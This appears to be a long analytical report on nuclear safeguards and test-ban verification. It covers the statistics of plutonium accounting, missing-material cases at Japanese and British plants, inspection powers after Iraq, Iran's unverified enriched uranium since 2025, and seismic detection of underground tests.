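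To decide whether an individual difference is suspicious, the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from past inspections, because its true value is unknown. Burr and colleagues considered a case with ten paired measurements from each of three earlier inspections, in which random and systematic errors were equally large. An analyst who set the limit at 1.65 estimated standard deviations would expect a false alarm rate of 5%, but the probability that the actual rate was 5% or less would be only 38%. To be 99% sure of staying within 5%, the analyst would need a limit of 2.94, or 4.23 if the systematic error was four times the random error. The IAEA commonly uses 3. Inspectors who work from few past measurements can therefore raise false alarms about honest operators more often than they expect. A higher limit reduces these false alarms but misses more real losses.

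### Miller's criticism

Miller argued that, at large plants, the IAEA could not meet its goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium by accounting. He did not claim that anyone had diverted plutonium. He thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance standards because safeguards would lose credibility if inspectors could not meet their own goals, and because weak international standards would leave national systems too weak to deter thieves within a plant.

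The IAEA had already recognised the difficulty, and for a time it used an "accountancy verification goal" based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. Lyman found that the term was missing from the 1991 Safeguards Criteria and the 2001 edition of the glossary. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, since inspectors no longer had an official excuse for missing the 8 kg goal. Lyman suspected that the change concealed how poorly accounting performed. Both readings are possible, but the IAEA still publishes the 1% uncertainty, and anyone who knows a plant's throughput can use it to estimate how large a loss accounting could detect there.

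Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the chemical processing area, weekly balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Fifteen years later, Lyman judged that little had changed. His best evidence on measurement errors was that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%. This is weak evidence, because the IAEA has since explained that it never revised the plant-wide values, which reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago. Still, an annual balance at Rokkasho would need a thirtyfold improvement to be sensitive to 8 kg, and none of the evidence suggests anything close to that.

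### More frequent balances

Weekly balances address the problem because each covers less material. At Miller's throughput, about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week. If the uncertainty were still 1%, sigma-MUF would be about 1.4 kg and the smallest detectable loss just under 5 kg. This matches Miller's finding that weekly balances could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity.

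Fifty-two tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would also produce two or three false alarms at a plant that had lost no material. Statisticians usually set the limits so that the probability of any false alarm over the year is 5%. If the weekly tests were independent, each would need a limit of about 3.1 sigma-MUF. The smallest detectable loss would then rise to nearly 7 kg, which is still within the goal.

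The practical obstacle is that a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to produce anything. Near-real-time accountancy lets the plant keep running. The operator measures or estimates the material in each tank and vessel and promptly sends the data, with the uncertainties, to the IAEA. The accuracy of the balance is then limited by the estimates of what is in the equipment, which the arithmetic above leaves out. Lyman doubted that the estimates were good enough, and pointed to a 2005 leak at a British plant that went undetected for months although the operator had described the method as fully operational there.

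Frequent balances are also less effective against slow diversion. A state that removed 8 kg evenly over a year would take about 150 g a week, roughly a tenth of the weekly sigma-MUF. To detect this, analysts have to add the weekly results together, and the errors add up too. If the weekly errors were all independent, the year's total would have a standard deviation of about 10 kg. If one uncorrected calibration error ran through all 52 weeks, it would be 75 kg again. Real plants lie somewhere between. Even with independent errors, a single test on the year's total would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the 8 kg. Burr and colleagues report that frequent testing does slightly worse than one annual test against slow diversion, but they still regard near-real-time accountancy as valuable because it does much better against a sudden loss.

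Some statistical tests look for a pattern across successive balances. A common one, Page's test, keeps a running total. After each period the analyst divides MUF by its standard deviation, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to the total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, a steady loss of one standard deviation per period would raise the total by 0.5 per period on average, so the total would cross the limit after about eight periods, even if no single balance looked unusual. A large allowance with a low limit suits abrupt losses, and a small allowance with a high limit suits slow ones, so Burr and colleagues consider it reasonable to run both.

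Analysts first have to correct for a link between neighbouring balances. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so overestimating it makes the first period appear to gain material and the next appear to lose it. The standard correction predicts each MUF from the earlier ones, assuming nothing is missing, and tests only the difference between the actual and predicted values. According to Shoman and Honnold, this correction combined with Page's test performs well against most patterns of loss. But its detection probability has no simple formula, unlike that of a single balance, so analysts have to estimate it by simulating one assumed pattern of loss at a time.

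### Process data, seals and cameras

Operators also record temperatures, pressures and tank levels to run the plant. These readings do not measure plutonium or uranium directly, but they are often precise, and a diversion might disturb them. Shoman and Honnold tested whether a machine-learning program could use such data to find losses in a simulated enrichment plant. They scored it from 0 to 1, penalising both missed losses and false alarms. When trained on one pattern of loss, it scored 0.99 on that pattern but 0.02 and 0.00 on two others. Training it instead on deliberately unrealistic, randomised losses raised those two scores to 0.60 and 0.57, but its score on the first pattern fell to 0.41 and it did somewhat worse when nothing was missing. These scores come from simulated data and are not detection probabilities, but they suggest that a detector trained on known forms of cheating may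 be of little use against a new one. Inspectors would also need assurance that the operator had not altered the readings, and Burr and colleagues noted that no method for this yet existed in international safeguards.

Seals and cameras reduce the amount of material that inspectors need to measure again and the number of ways to remove it unseen, but they do not make the measurements more accurate. If an inspector seals a container after measuring it and the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA relies on this at reactors that run for more than a year between refuellings. If a core has stayed under seal since the last inspection, inspectors do not check its fuel until the operator next opens it. Cameras can show whether anyone moved material by a route that avoids the measuring points.

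Miller's 246 kg is the limit for annual accounting alone. The strongest reply to Miller is that a diverter at Rokkasho would also have to get plutonium out of a heavily shielded plant past cameras, radiation detectors and inspectors. But nobody has put a comparable number on these safeguards. Burr and colleagues left cameras and remote radiation detectors out of their calculations because the detection probability of these devices is hard to quantify. The IAEA may well be able to detect the loss of 8 kg at a large plant, but this cannot be confirmed from the published statistics.

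Lyman noticed the same gap in 2005, when he had seen no report claiming that the Rokkasho safeguards could meet the IAEA's detection goals. He considered the system, the product of a large multinational effort since the early 1990s, the most advanced of its kind, but he had reservations. To save money, the IAEA shared an analytical laboratory with the operator, which created a risk of tampering. The team that designed the system also named open cooperation among the IAEA, Japan and the operator as "the most important factor leading to the success", and a government planning a diversion would not offer that cooperation.

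NPPP (2014), a research project at the University of Texas, observed that experts had spent decades discussing ways to improve safeguards. It blamed the lack of action on the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections, governments' concerns about sovereignty, and cost. It wanted governments to freeze the expansion of spent-fuel recycling until inspectors could safeguard the plants adequately.

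### Rokkasho in 2026

At Rokkasho, delays have had much the same effect as a freeze. Construction began in 1993, and the plant was already in start-up tests when Lyman wrote. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th postponement. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) attributes this postponement largely to the review of the plant's earthquake-resistant design. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the governor of the prefecture said in May 2026 that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. The national government maintained that the deadline was unchanged.

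Under the company's provisional plan of January 2026, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the six months to March 2028. In the financial year 2030 it would reach 400 tonnes of fuel and 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, half the capacity that Miller assumed. With the same 1% uncertainty and one stocktaking a year, the smallest detectable loss would then be about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities. Even for the first 0.6 tonnes, treated as a single balance, it would be about 20 kg.

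## What the accounts missed or could not settle

Rokkasho has yet to operate commercially, but older plants in Japan and Europe have run for decades. Several have reported gaps in their plutonium accounts far larger than 8 kg, which operators and inspectors took months or years to explain.

### Plutonium dust at the Tokai fuel plant

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Staff handled the powder in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, the government-funded corporation PNC, noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking inside the equipment. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), engineers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to remain in each of 17 boxes, but three of them held a total of 43 kg.

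PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory built an instrument to measure this hold-up without opening the boxes. Lyman puts its uncertainty at about 15%, mostly because of measurement biases. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Most of it was probably dust, but a 15% uncertainty on 69 kg is about 10 kg, so the instrument could have given much the same reading if 8 kg had left the building. The IAEA could not exclude that with 95% confidence.

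The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted, and the dispute stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's calculation, disclosed it in May 1994. Japanese officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue in April. They also admitted that they had known of the problem since 1988 and had left the discrepancy out of their records of the plant's total until the institute asked about it. Both sides could have been right, because an operator can know where nearly all of its plutonium is and still be unable to account for the last 8 kg.

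After the disclosure, PNC shut the plant, recovered the powder, and installed new glove boxes and better instruments. The work cost $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the dispute became public, PNC announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg, which could still exceed one significant quantity.

Lyman describes a second problem at the same site. Decades of fuel research had left scrap containing between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium, according to press accounts, and much of it was too contaminated for the available instruments to measure well. Their measurements of the worst scrap had an uncertainty of 10% to 50%, while the IAEA expects 4%. If the scrap held 150 kg and the uncertainty was 10%, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be more than six significant quantities. Japan agreed in 1998 to a five-year programme to purify the scrap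 so that a laboratory sample would represent the whole. Lyman could find no public account of how the programme ended.

### 206 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant

A separate plant at Tokai had been extracting plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had recovered about 6.9 tonnes, 206 kg less than the fuel's estimated plutonium content. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the estimate, or about 25 significant quantities.

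This was a shipper/receiver difference, and because the larger number was only an estimate, some of the "missing" plutonium might never have existed. The rest could have gone into liquid waste, which the operator had measured poorly for years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the waste tanks, and that in 1998 the IAEA told the Japanese authorities its results differed from the operator's declarations. Further studies while the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000 led to better ways of preparing and analysing samples.

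In April 2003 the government cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives its breakdown of the other 147 kg:

- 106 kg had gone into high-level liquid waste, some of which the operator had since turned into glass
- 29 kg had decayed in storage, because one isotope of plutonium is short-lived
- 12 kg had probably stayed in the metal tubes that held the fuel

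The science ministry blamed a computational error and said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium. It also said the IAEA had endorsed the findings. The IAEA had said in January that it remained confident there had been no diversion.

Lyman questioned how the government could have such precise figures for waste and fuel tubes. An error of 8% in the waste figure alone would exceed a significant quantity, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% for stored waste. The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8% of the plutonium that went through the plant, which is unremarkable for this kind of measurement, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. The government's only explanation is that it is difficult to estimate how much plutonium a reactor produces.

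### The leak at Thorp

At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, plutonium left the process through a leak rather than theft. A pipe broke where it entered one of the tanks used to measure dissolved fuel, and the liquid collected on the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell. Reports differ on how much escaped. *Culture clubbed*, in Nuclear Engineering International, gives the safety regulator's figures of about 83 cubic metres of acid containing some 22 tonnes of fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. The leak began before 28 August 2004, and staff found it on 20 April 2005.

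Staff had missed earlier signs. The gauge that should have shown liquid rising in the cell's sump did not work properly, and supervisors had grown used to its alarms. On 28 August a sample from the sump contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, where there should have been only dilute acid. Nobody acted on that result or on two more positive samples, in November and February. The operator's own inquiry, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International, found that a computer link had been down when the August result came through, so the laboratory faxed the figure, and nobody entered it into the system until after the discovery.

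The material accounts exposed the leak. Thorp processed fuel in batches called campaigns, and after each one staff calculated the shipper/receiver difference, which was normally within 0.45%. On 17 March 2005 they calculated a 3% difference for a campaign that had ended in January. An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected a mistake in the complicated calculations, and the first figures for the next campaign seemed to show no significant loss, so work continued. In mid-April the final figures showed differences of 3.9% for the campaign before that one and 9% for the campaign after it. Managers asked for a camera inspection over the weekend, but operations staff, who had not been told why it was urgent, put it off. They found the leaked liquid a few days later.

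Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, note that these accounts could take more than a month to produce after a campaign and existed to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. But eight months is slow for that purpose too, since Euratom, the European safeguards authority, was working to the same one-month goal as the IAEA. Euratom had access to the operator's accounts and ran its own statistical tests on process data, yet Lyman saw no indication that its inspectors found the leak sooner than the operator.

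The operator recovered the liquid in May 2005 and later paid a £500,000 fine for breaching its licence. It did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

The Thorp case gives some support to material accounting, which revealed a loss that the safety instruments had missed. It also shows how people treat an alarm they expect to be false. Everyone interviewed in the operator's inquiry had believed that a loss this large could only be a paperwork error, which would have been a reasonable guess in most of the earlier cases at other plants.

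### What delay costs

Nobody has shown that anyone diverted plutonium in any of these cases. The known causes were dust, waste, poor estimates and a broken pipe. A rule that treated every gap above 8 kg as a violation would have led the IAEA to accuse Japan at least twice, probably wrongly both times.

Lyman argues that the IAEA is so reluctant to turn an unresolved discrepancy into a finding against a state that some discrepancies have stood for years or even decades. Japan is one example. Another is a French fuel plant at Cadarache, where Euratom reported an "unacceptable amount" of unaccounted-for plutonium in 2002. The explanation involved differences between the inspectors' and the operator's measurements, as well as old, poorly described material. Euratom repeated its finding in its 2003 report and had accepted the explanation by September 2004.

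If material has been diverted, a slow investigation may give a well-prepared state time to finish its weapon. Even if the explanation is innocent, the inspectors' test is less sensitive until someone finds the cause. At the Tokai fuel plant, the 10 kg of uncertainty about the dust could also have hidden a new theft.

These waits ended when someone opened the glove boxes, sampled the waste tanks or put a camera into the cell, and better statistics would not have ended them. Each of these steps required the cooperation of the operator or the government. Japan and Britain were slow to investigate but did not refuse outright, whereas a state hiding something would have every reason to refuse.

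### Iraq's undeclared programme

All of these gaps appeared in the accounts because somebody had declared the material. A country's accounts can balance perfectly even if it also has a secret enrichment plant, just as a count of declared AI chips could be exact in a country with an undeclared data centre.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers to search the country than any safeguards agreement allowed. They discovered a large programme to enrich uranium by several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that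 the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Iraq also planned to use material that the IAEA did check. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its safeguarded research reactors. The war interrupted the plan before Iraq had made a weapon. Inspectors would have noticed at their next visit that the fuel was gone, but Iraq aimed to have a bomb soon afterwards. Cochran later raised this problem with the one-month goal.

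The IAEA had more legal authority than it used. The model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, and allows "special inspections" when the state's information is inadequate. But routine inspections had concentrated on declared plants, and the IAEA had never used a special inspection to look for an undeclared one. Its Board reaffirmed the power to conduct special inspections in 1992.

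North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the plant and concluded that the separation had taken place more than once, so the declaration might have left out some plutonium. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold waste from the process. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found a discrepancy that an ordinary material balance could not have revealed, but without access to the waste they could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

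### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to Iraq with Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was supposed to produce proposals within two years, in time for the treaty's 1995 review conference. Its staff divided the proposals according to whether the IAEA already had the legal authority to carry them out. In 1995 the Board accepted those that needed no new authority, including environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter. The rest required states to accept new obligations and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

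A state with an Additional Protocol declares more than its nuclear material. It reports research on the fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved, along with uranium mines, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then visit these places to resolve questions or check that nothing undeclared is there. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The state may arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets, provided inspectors can still get the answer they need.

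Environmental sampling usually means wiping surfaces with a cloth. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5%, a particle at 60% needs an explanation. The method depends on an inspector reaching a contaminated surface, so it is much better at revealing undeclared work at a known site than at finding an unknown one. Inspectors also have to work out where the particles came from. After they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the particles with parts from Pakistan and in 2005 judged that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the contamination.

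The protocol is voluntary, and it does not guarantee that the IAEA will find a secret plant. Lyman notes that the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded this.

### Judging the state as a whole

As it received more information, the IAEA began to evaluate each country as a whole instead of adding up results from separate plants. In what it calls the state-level approach, analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain weapon material. It could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one or import what it needs. The analysts then estimate how long each step would take that state, given its existing facilities and skills, and decide which steps the inspectors most need to be able to detect. A country with power reactors but no reprocessing or enrichment experience therefore gets a different inspection plan from one with a large enrichment industry.

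The approach combines inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and intelligence from governments. It can expose inconsistencies that a plant's material balance would never show, such as purchases of equipment for a process the state says it does not use. Some member states, notably Russia, objected that it gave IAEA staff too much discretion and might let intelligence from other governments determine which states were inspected most intensively. In its 2014 paper for the Board, the IAEA replied that it would rely on objective factors and stay within each state's safeguards agreement.

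The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot test such a judgement the way they can test MUF against its sigma. The old method was easier to defend as treating states equally, but it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. In 2022 it removed IAEA cameras, including those in workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA uses seals, cameras and repeated visits to keep an unbroken record that whatever inspectors have checked remains as they left it. It calls this continuity of knowledge, and Iran's actions broke it. After such a break, inspectors have to measure everything again and work out what could have happened in the meantime, even if the cameras are switched back on.

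Inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared uranium until June 2025. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the Israeli and American attacks that month. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the roughly 90% that weapon makers prefer.

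On 12 June 2025 Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and the inspectors never went. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in, or whether it contains nuclear material. The article draws on the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026. Iran has not let inspectors see the plant or its design plans, or return to any of the bombed sites.

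In its June 2026 report, which All Israel News quotes, the IAEA wrote that it could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching. Rafael Grossi, its director general, said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency and Western governments also think most of the stock survived the attacks. Inspectors have not been able to confirm either belief. By November the material had gone unverified for 17 months, while the IAEA aims to detect a loss of such uranium within one month.

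Inspections elsewhere in Iran have continued. In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, and in September 2026 they visited the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. These visits can confirm that declared fuel is still in place, but they provide no information about the 440.9 kg.

Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also raised the issue of the confidentiality of inspection data, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran says it is committed to resuming safeguards when conditions permit. The IAEA has suggested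 gradual steps and says it could send inspectors at short notice.

If inspectors do return, they will face the Tokai problem on a larger scale. Bombing may have buried, scattered or destroyed some of the uranium, so even an honest account could fall well short of 440.9 kg. A shortfall could equally mean that Iran had moved material to a place inspectors don't know about. To begin to tell which had happened, they would have to dig out and measure what remained, and estimate how much the explosions had made impossible to measure.

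## Detecting an underground test and estimating its size

Inspectors can measure little of the uranium that a state has moved out of their reach, but an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record it. Seismologists have to work out from those records where the event happened, what caused it and how large it was. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the main question is whether a nuclear explosion took place at all. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to test underground up to 150 kilotons (kt) of TNT, so checking compliance depended on how accurately each could measure the other's explosions.

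### From shaking ground to a location

An underground explosion crushes the rock around it. Farther out, the rock only compresses and springs back, and this movement spreads as seismic waves. Body waves pass through the Earth's interior. The fastest of these, P waves, push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60% of the speed of P waves. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and arrive last.

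Modern seismometers can register movements about as small as the spacing between atoms. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that noise from wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic limits what they can detect. Engineers reduce the noise by choosing quiet sites and lowering instruments into boreholes about 100 metres deep. They also build arrays, which are clusters of seismometers a short distance apart. A wave from a known direction reaches each instrument at a predictable moment, so a computer can align the records and add them together, which strengthens the signal while the random noise partly cancels. In July 1985 an array in Norway, with 25 instruments in a circle 3 km across, recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kt from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise.

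Locating a seismic event usually takes records from more than one station. A good station picks up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many from nearby sources, so analysts must first decide which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then look for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best explain when the waves arrived. Finding these four unknowns takes at least four measurements, usually the P wave's arrival times at four stations. Two stations can be enough if analysts also use the S wave and the direction the waves came from. The S wave is slower, so its delay behind the P wave shows how far away the event was. If P waves travel at 8 km per second and S waves at 60% of that speed, the delay grows by about 8 seconds for every 100 km.

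The estimated location is never exact, because waves travel at different speeds through different rock and nobody has a perfect map of the Earth's interior. Analysts therefore publish an ellipse that usually has a 95% chance of containing the event. They can shrink it by studying earlier nearby events whose true locations they know. The ellipse's size matters because the 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, about the area of a circle 18 km in radius.

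In seismic monitoring, an event counts as detected when enough stations record it for analysts to locate it. The Office of Technology Assessment required four stations, while the US National Research Council's 2012 report, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, required three. Both defined a network's detection threshold as the smallest event it would detect with 90% probability. Suppose ten stations each have an independent 50% chance of recording a weak event. The chance that at least three record it is about 95%, but the chance that at least four do is about 83%, so the network would meet the 90% standard only under the three-station rule.

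### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists describe the strength of a P wave by its body-wave magnitude, written mb:

mb = log(A/T) + correction

Here A is the largest vertical ground movement in the first few seconds of the P wave, and T is the period, the time one oscillation takes. The correction allows for the event's depth and its distance from the station. Because the logarithm is to base 10, the ground moves ten times as far in a magnitude 5 event as in a magnitude 4 event at the same distance and period. Analysts average the results from several stations to get the event's magnitude.

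For small events this average used to come out too high because it left out stations where noise hid the signal. For example, without noise, six stations might measure values scattered around an event's true magnitude of 4.0. If noise hides the three weakest signals, the other three might average 4.5. In the late 1970s American seismologists found that such errors had inflated the magnitudes of small Soviet events by 0.2 to 0.4, so their network had been able to detect explosions as little as half the size they had thought. Analysts now use a statistical method that also accounts for the stations that detected no signal.

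The step from magnitude to yield, the energy of the explosion, relies on past tests of known size. The National Research Council used the formula:

mb = a + b log(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the constant a depends mainly on how well the rock beneath the site transmits P waves. The value of a is 4.45 for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for the American site in Nevada. The value of b is 0.75 for most past tests above about 1 kt, because testers buried larger devices deeper. For explosions of different sizes at the same depth, b is 1. The council also used 1 for events below magnitude 4, because it thought small tests were unlikely to take place at the depths that 0.75 implies.

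An event of magnitude 3.8 in rock like Kazakhstan's therefore has a yield of about 0.22 kt, or 220 tonnes, since log(Y) = 3.8 − 4.45 = −0.65. In rock like Nevada's, the same magnitude corresponds to 560 tonnes. If b were 0.75, the figure for Kazakhstan would fall to about 140 tonnes. The council preferred the larger estimates because they do not overstate what a network can detect.

These figures assume the explosion took place in hard rock and passed its energy efficiently into the ground. Dry, porous rock weakens the signal, and so does decoupling, in which the tester sets off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that under such conditions, yields that produce the same magnitude can differ by a factor of about ten.

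### What the treaty network can find

The 1996 treaty specifies an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Its 50 primary seismic stations, many of them arrays, send data continuously to a centre in Vienna. Analysts request data from another 120 auxiliary seismic stations once the primary stations have detected something. Of the remaining stations, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 record very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere and 11 monitor the oceans. In April 2026 Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, gave the number of stations as 307.

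Planners designed the network to detect explosions of about 1 kt, or roughly magnitude 4, anywhere on Earth. By late 2007, with only 38 primary stations sending data, it was already doing better than that. The National Research Council gave these thresholds for a 90% chance of detection at three or more primary stations:

| Area | Magnitude | Yield where rock transmits waves well | Yield where it transmits them poorly |
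|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tonnes | 560 tonnes |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 220 tonnes |

The threshold varies partly because the stations are unevenly spread and some are noisier than others. It is highest in the far southern oceans, though underwater instruments there make up for much of the stations' weakness. It also varies with geology, because in old, stable regions such as North Korea and most of Russia, an explosion of a given size produces a higher magnitude than it would in Iran or much of Turkey, where hotter, more broken rock absorbs more of the energy. A single worldwide yield figure has to allow for the worst of these conditions.

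Statements by Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, show how much a single detection limit can simplify. In October 2025 he declared that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). In February 2026, a statement of the same title put the limit at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In April he told reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" below that level. He has said that two small seismic events in western China in June 2020 were far below it.

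The 500-tonne figure is close to the 560 tonnes that the council calculated for the least favourable rock, so it may be cautious for the world as a whole. The network can probably detect smaller explosions in much of Asia. But no published threshold supports Floyd's 2025 promise for explosions below a few hundred tonnes.

Unlike the IAEA's test for missing plutonium, the council's thresholds also do not include a false alarm rate. False alarms are still a practical problem. The data centre in Vienna has at times had to shut down its automatic processing of atmospheric sound because it produced too many.

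### Telling explosions from earthquakes

After detecting a seismic event, analysts still have to identify its cause. About 21 events of magnitude 4 or above occur worldwide each day, and about 210 of magnitude 3 or above. A method that wrongly classed 1% of them as explosions would produce about 77 false alarms a year at the higher threshold and nearly 770 at the lower one. Detecting smaller events therefore gives analysts more events to identify.

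Analysts can rule out an explosion for most seismic events from their location and depth. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in an implausible place for one. The deepest nuclear explosions had been about 2.5 km down, and hardly any holes had been drilled below 10 km, but many earthquakes start much deeper. Because depth estimates are uncertain, the office wanted analysts to be confident that an event was below 15 km before they ruled out an explosion on depth alone.

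For shallower events, seismologists compare the strengths of different types of wave. An explosion pushes outwards almost equally in all directions, which mainly produces P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which mainly produces S waves, and because the sliding surface is larger than an explosion's cavity, the waves tend to be longer. Earthquakes therefore send out stronger surface waves than explosions with the same body-wave magnitude (mb). Analysts compare mb with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, and an event with a high mb relative to its Ms looks like an explosion.

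Real explosions do not always match this theory. Early researchers expected them to produce almost none of the surface waves that shake the ground sideways, but some tests in the early 1960s produced strong ones. After that, seismologists gave little weight to a proposed method until it had worked on records of real explosions and earthquakes.

Comparing magnitudes is also harder for small explosions, because noise may hide their weak surface waves even when the P wave is clear. Analysts can then detect the event but cannot compare its two magnitudes. This is the main reason identification has traditionally needed a stronger signal than detection. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a good network entirely outside the Soviet Union would detect events of magnitude 3.5 there, but could identify events only down to the equivalent of about 1 kt. It wanted stations inside the country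 mainly to improve identification, since detection was already good.

The office wrote in 1988 that the identification threshold would always be higher than the detection threshold. Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Stations within about 1,600 km of an event record high-frequency P and S waves that fade over longer distances, and a high ratio of P to S at those frequencies is a sign of an explosion. One or two nearby stations may be enough to measure the ratio, so in some regions analysts can identify events about as small as the smallest that three stations can detect and locate. Where the rock absorbs S waves strongly, as in parts of the Middle East, analysts can identify only larger events, and the National Research Council wanted more work to establish how much larger.

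In 1988, advocates of using high-frequency signals believed that a network of 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside could monitor tests down to 1 kt, even muffled ones. Critics replied that the models behind this claim were too simple and that few sites might be quiet enough. The office considered the dispute unresolved until researchers collected more data. By 2012 governments were using these signals routinely, which supports the advocates' view that the method is useful but does not confirm their estimate for muffled tests.

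Chemical explosions are harder to distinguish from nuclear ones, because both are small, concentrated sources that push outwards. Large mines usually fire their charges as a rapid series of small blasts, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the seismic record. The absence of this pattern doesn't prove that an explosion was nuclear, since a mine may fire all its charges at once. Industrial blasts of more than 1 kt are rare, but when the office wrote, the United States alone had about 20 mines where blasts of around 0.2 kt were common.

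Only radioactive material can show that an explosion was nuclear. The most useful is xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and can seep through cracks in the rock for weeks. The council judged that it might be detectable beyond the test site after at least half of all underground tests near 1 kt or larger. Reactors that make medical isotopes release it too, and a few times a year the network records a suspicious sample that did not come from a test.

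The treaty leaves the final judgement to governments. Its technical staff locate events and publish a list that leaves out those that look clearly like earthquakes, but they do not declare that any event was a nuclear test.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea conducted all the nuclear tests that any state has declared this century, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. Floyd reported that the network detected all six. The National Research Council described the first two in detail, and they are the most useful for judging the network because they were the smallest.

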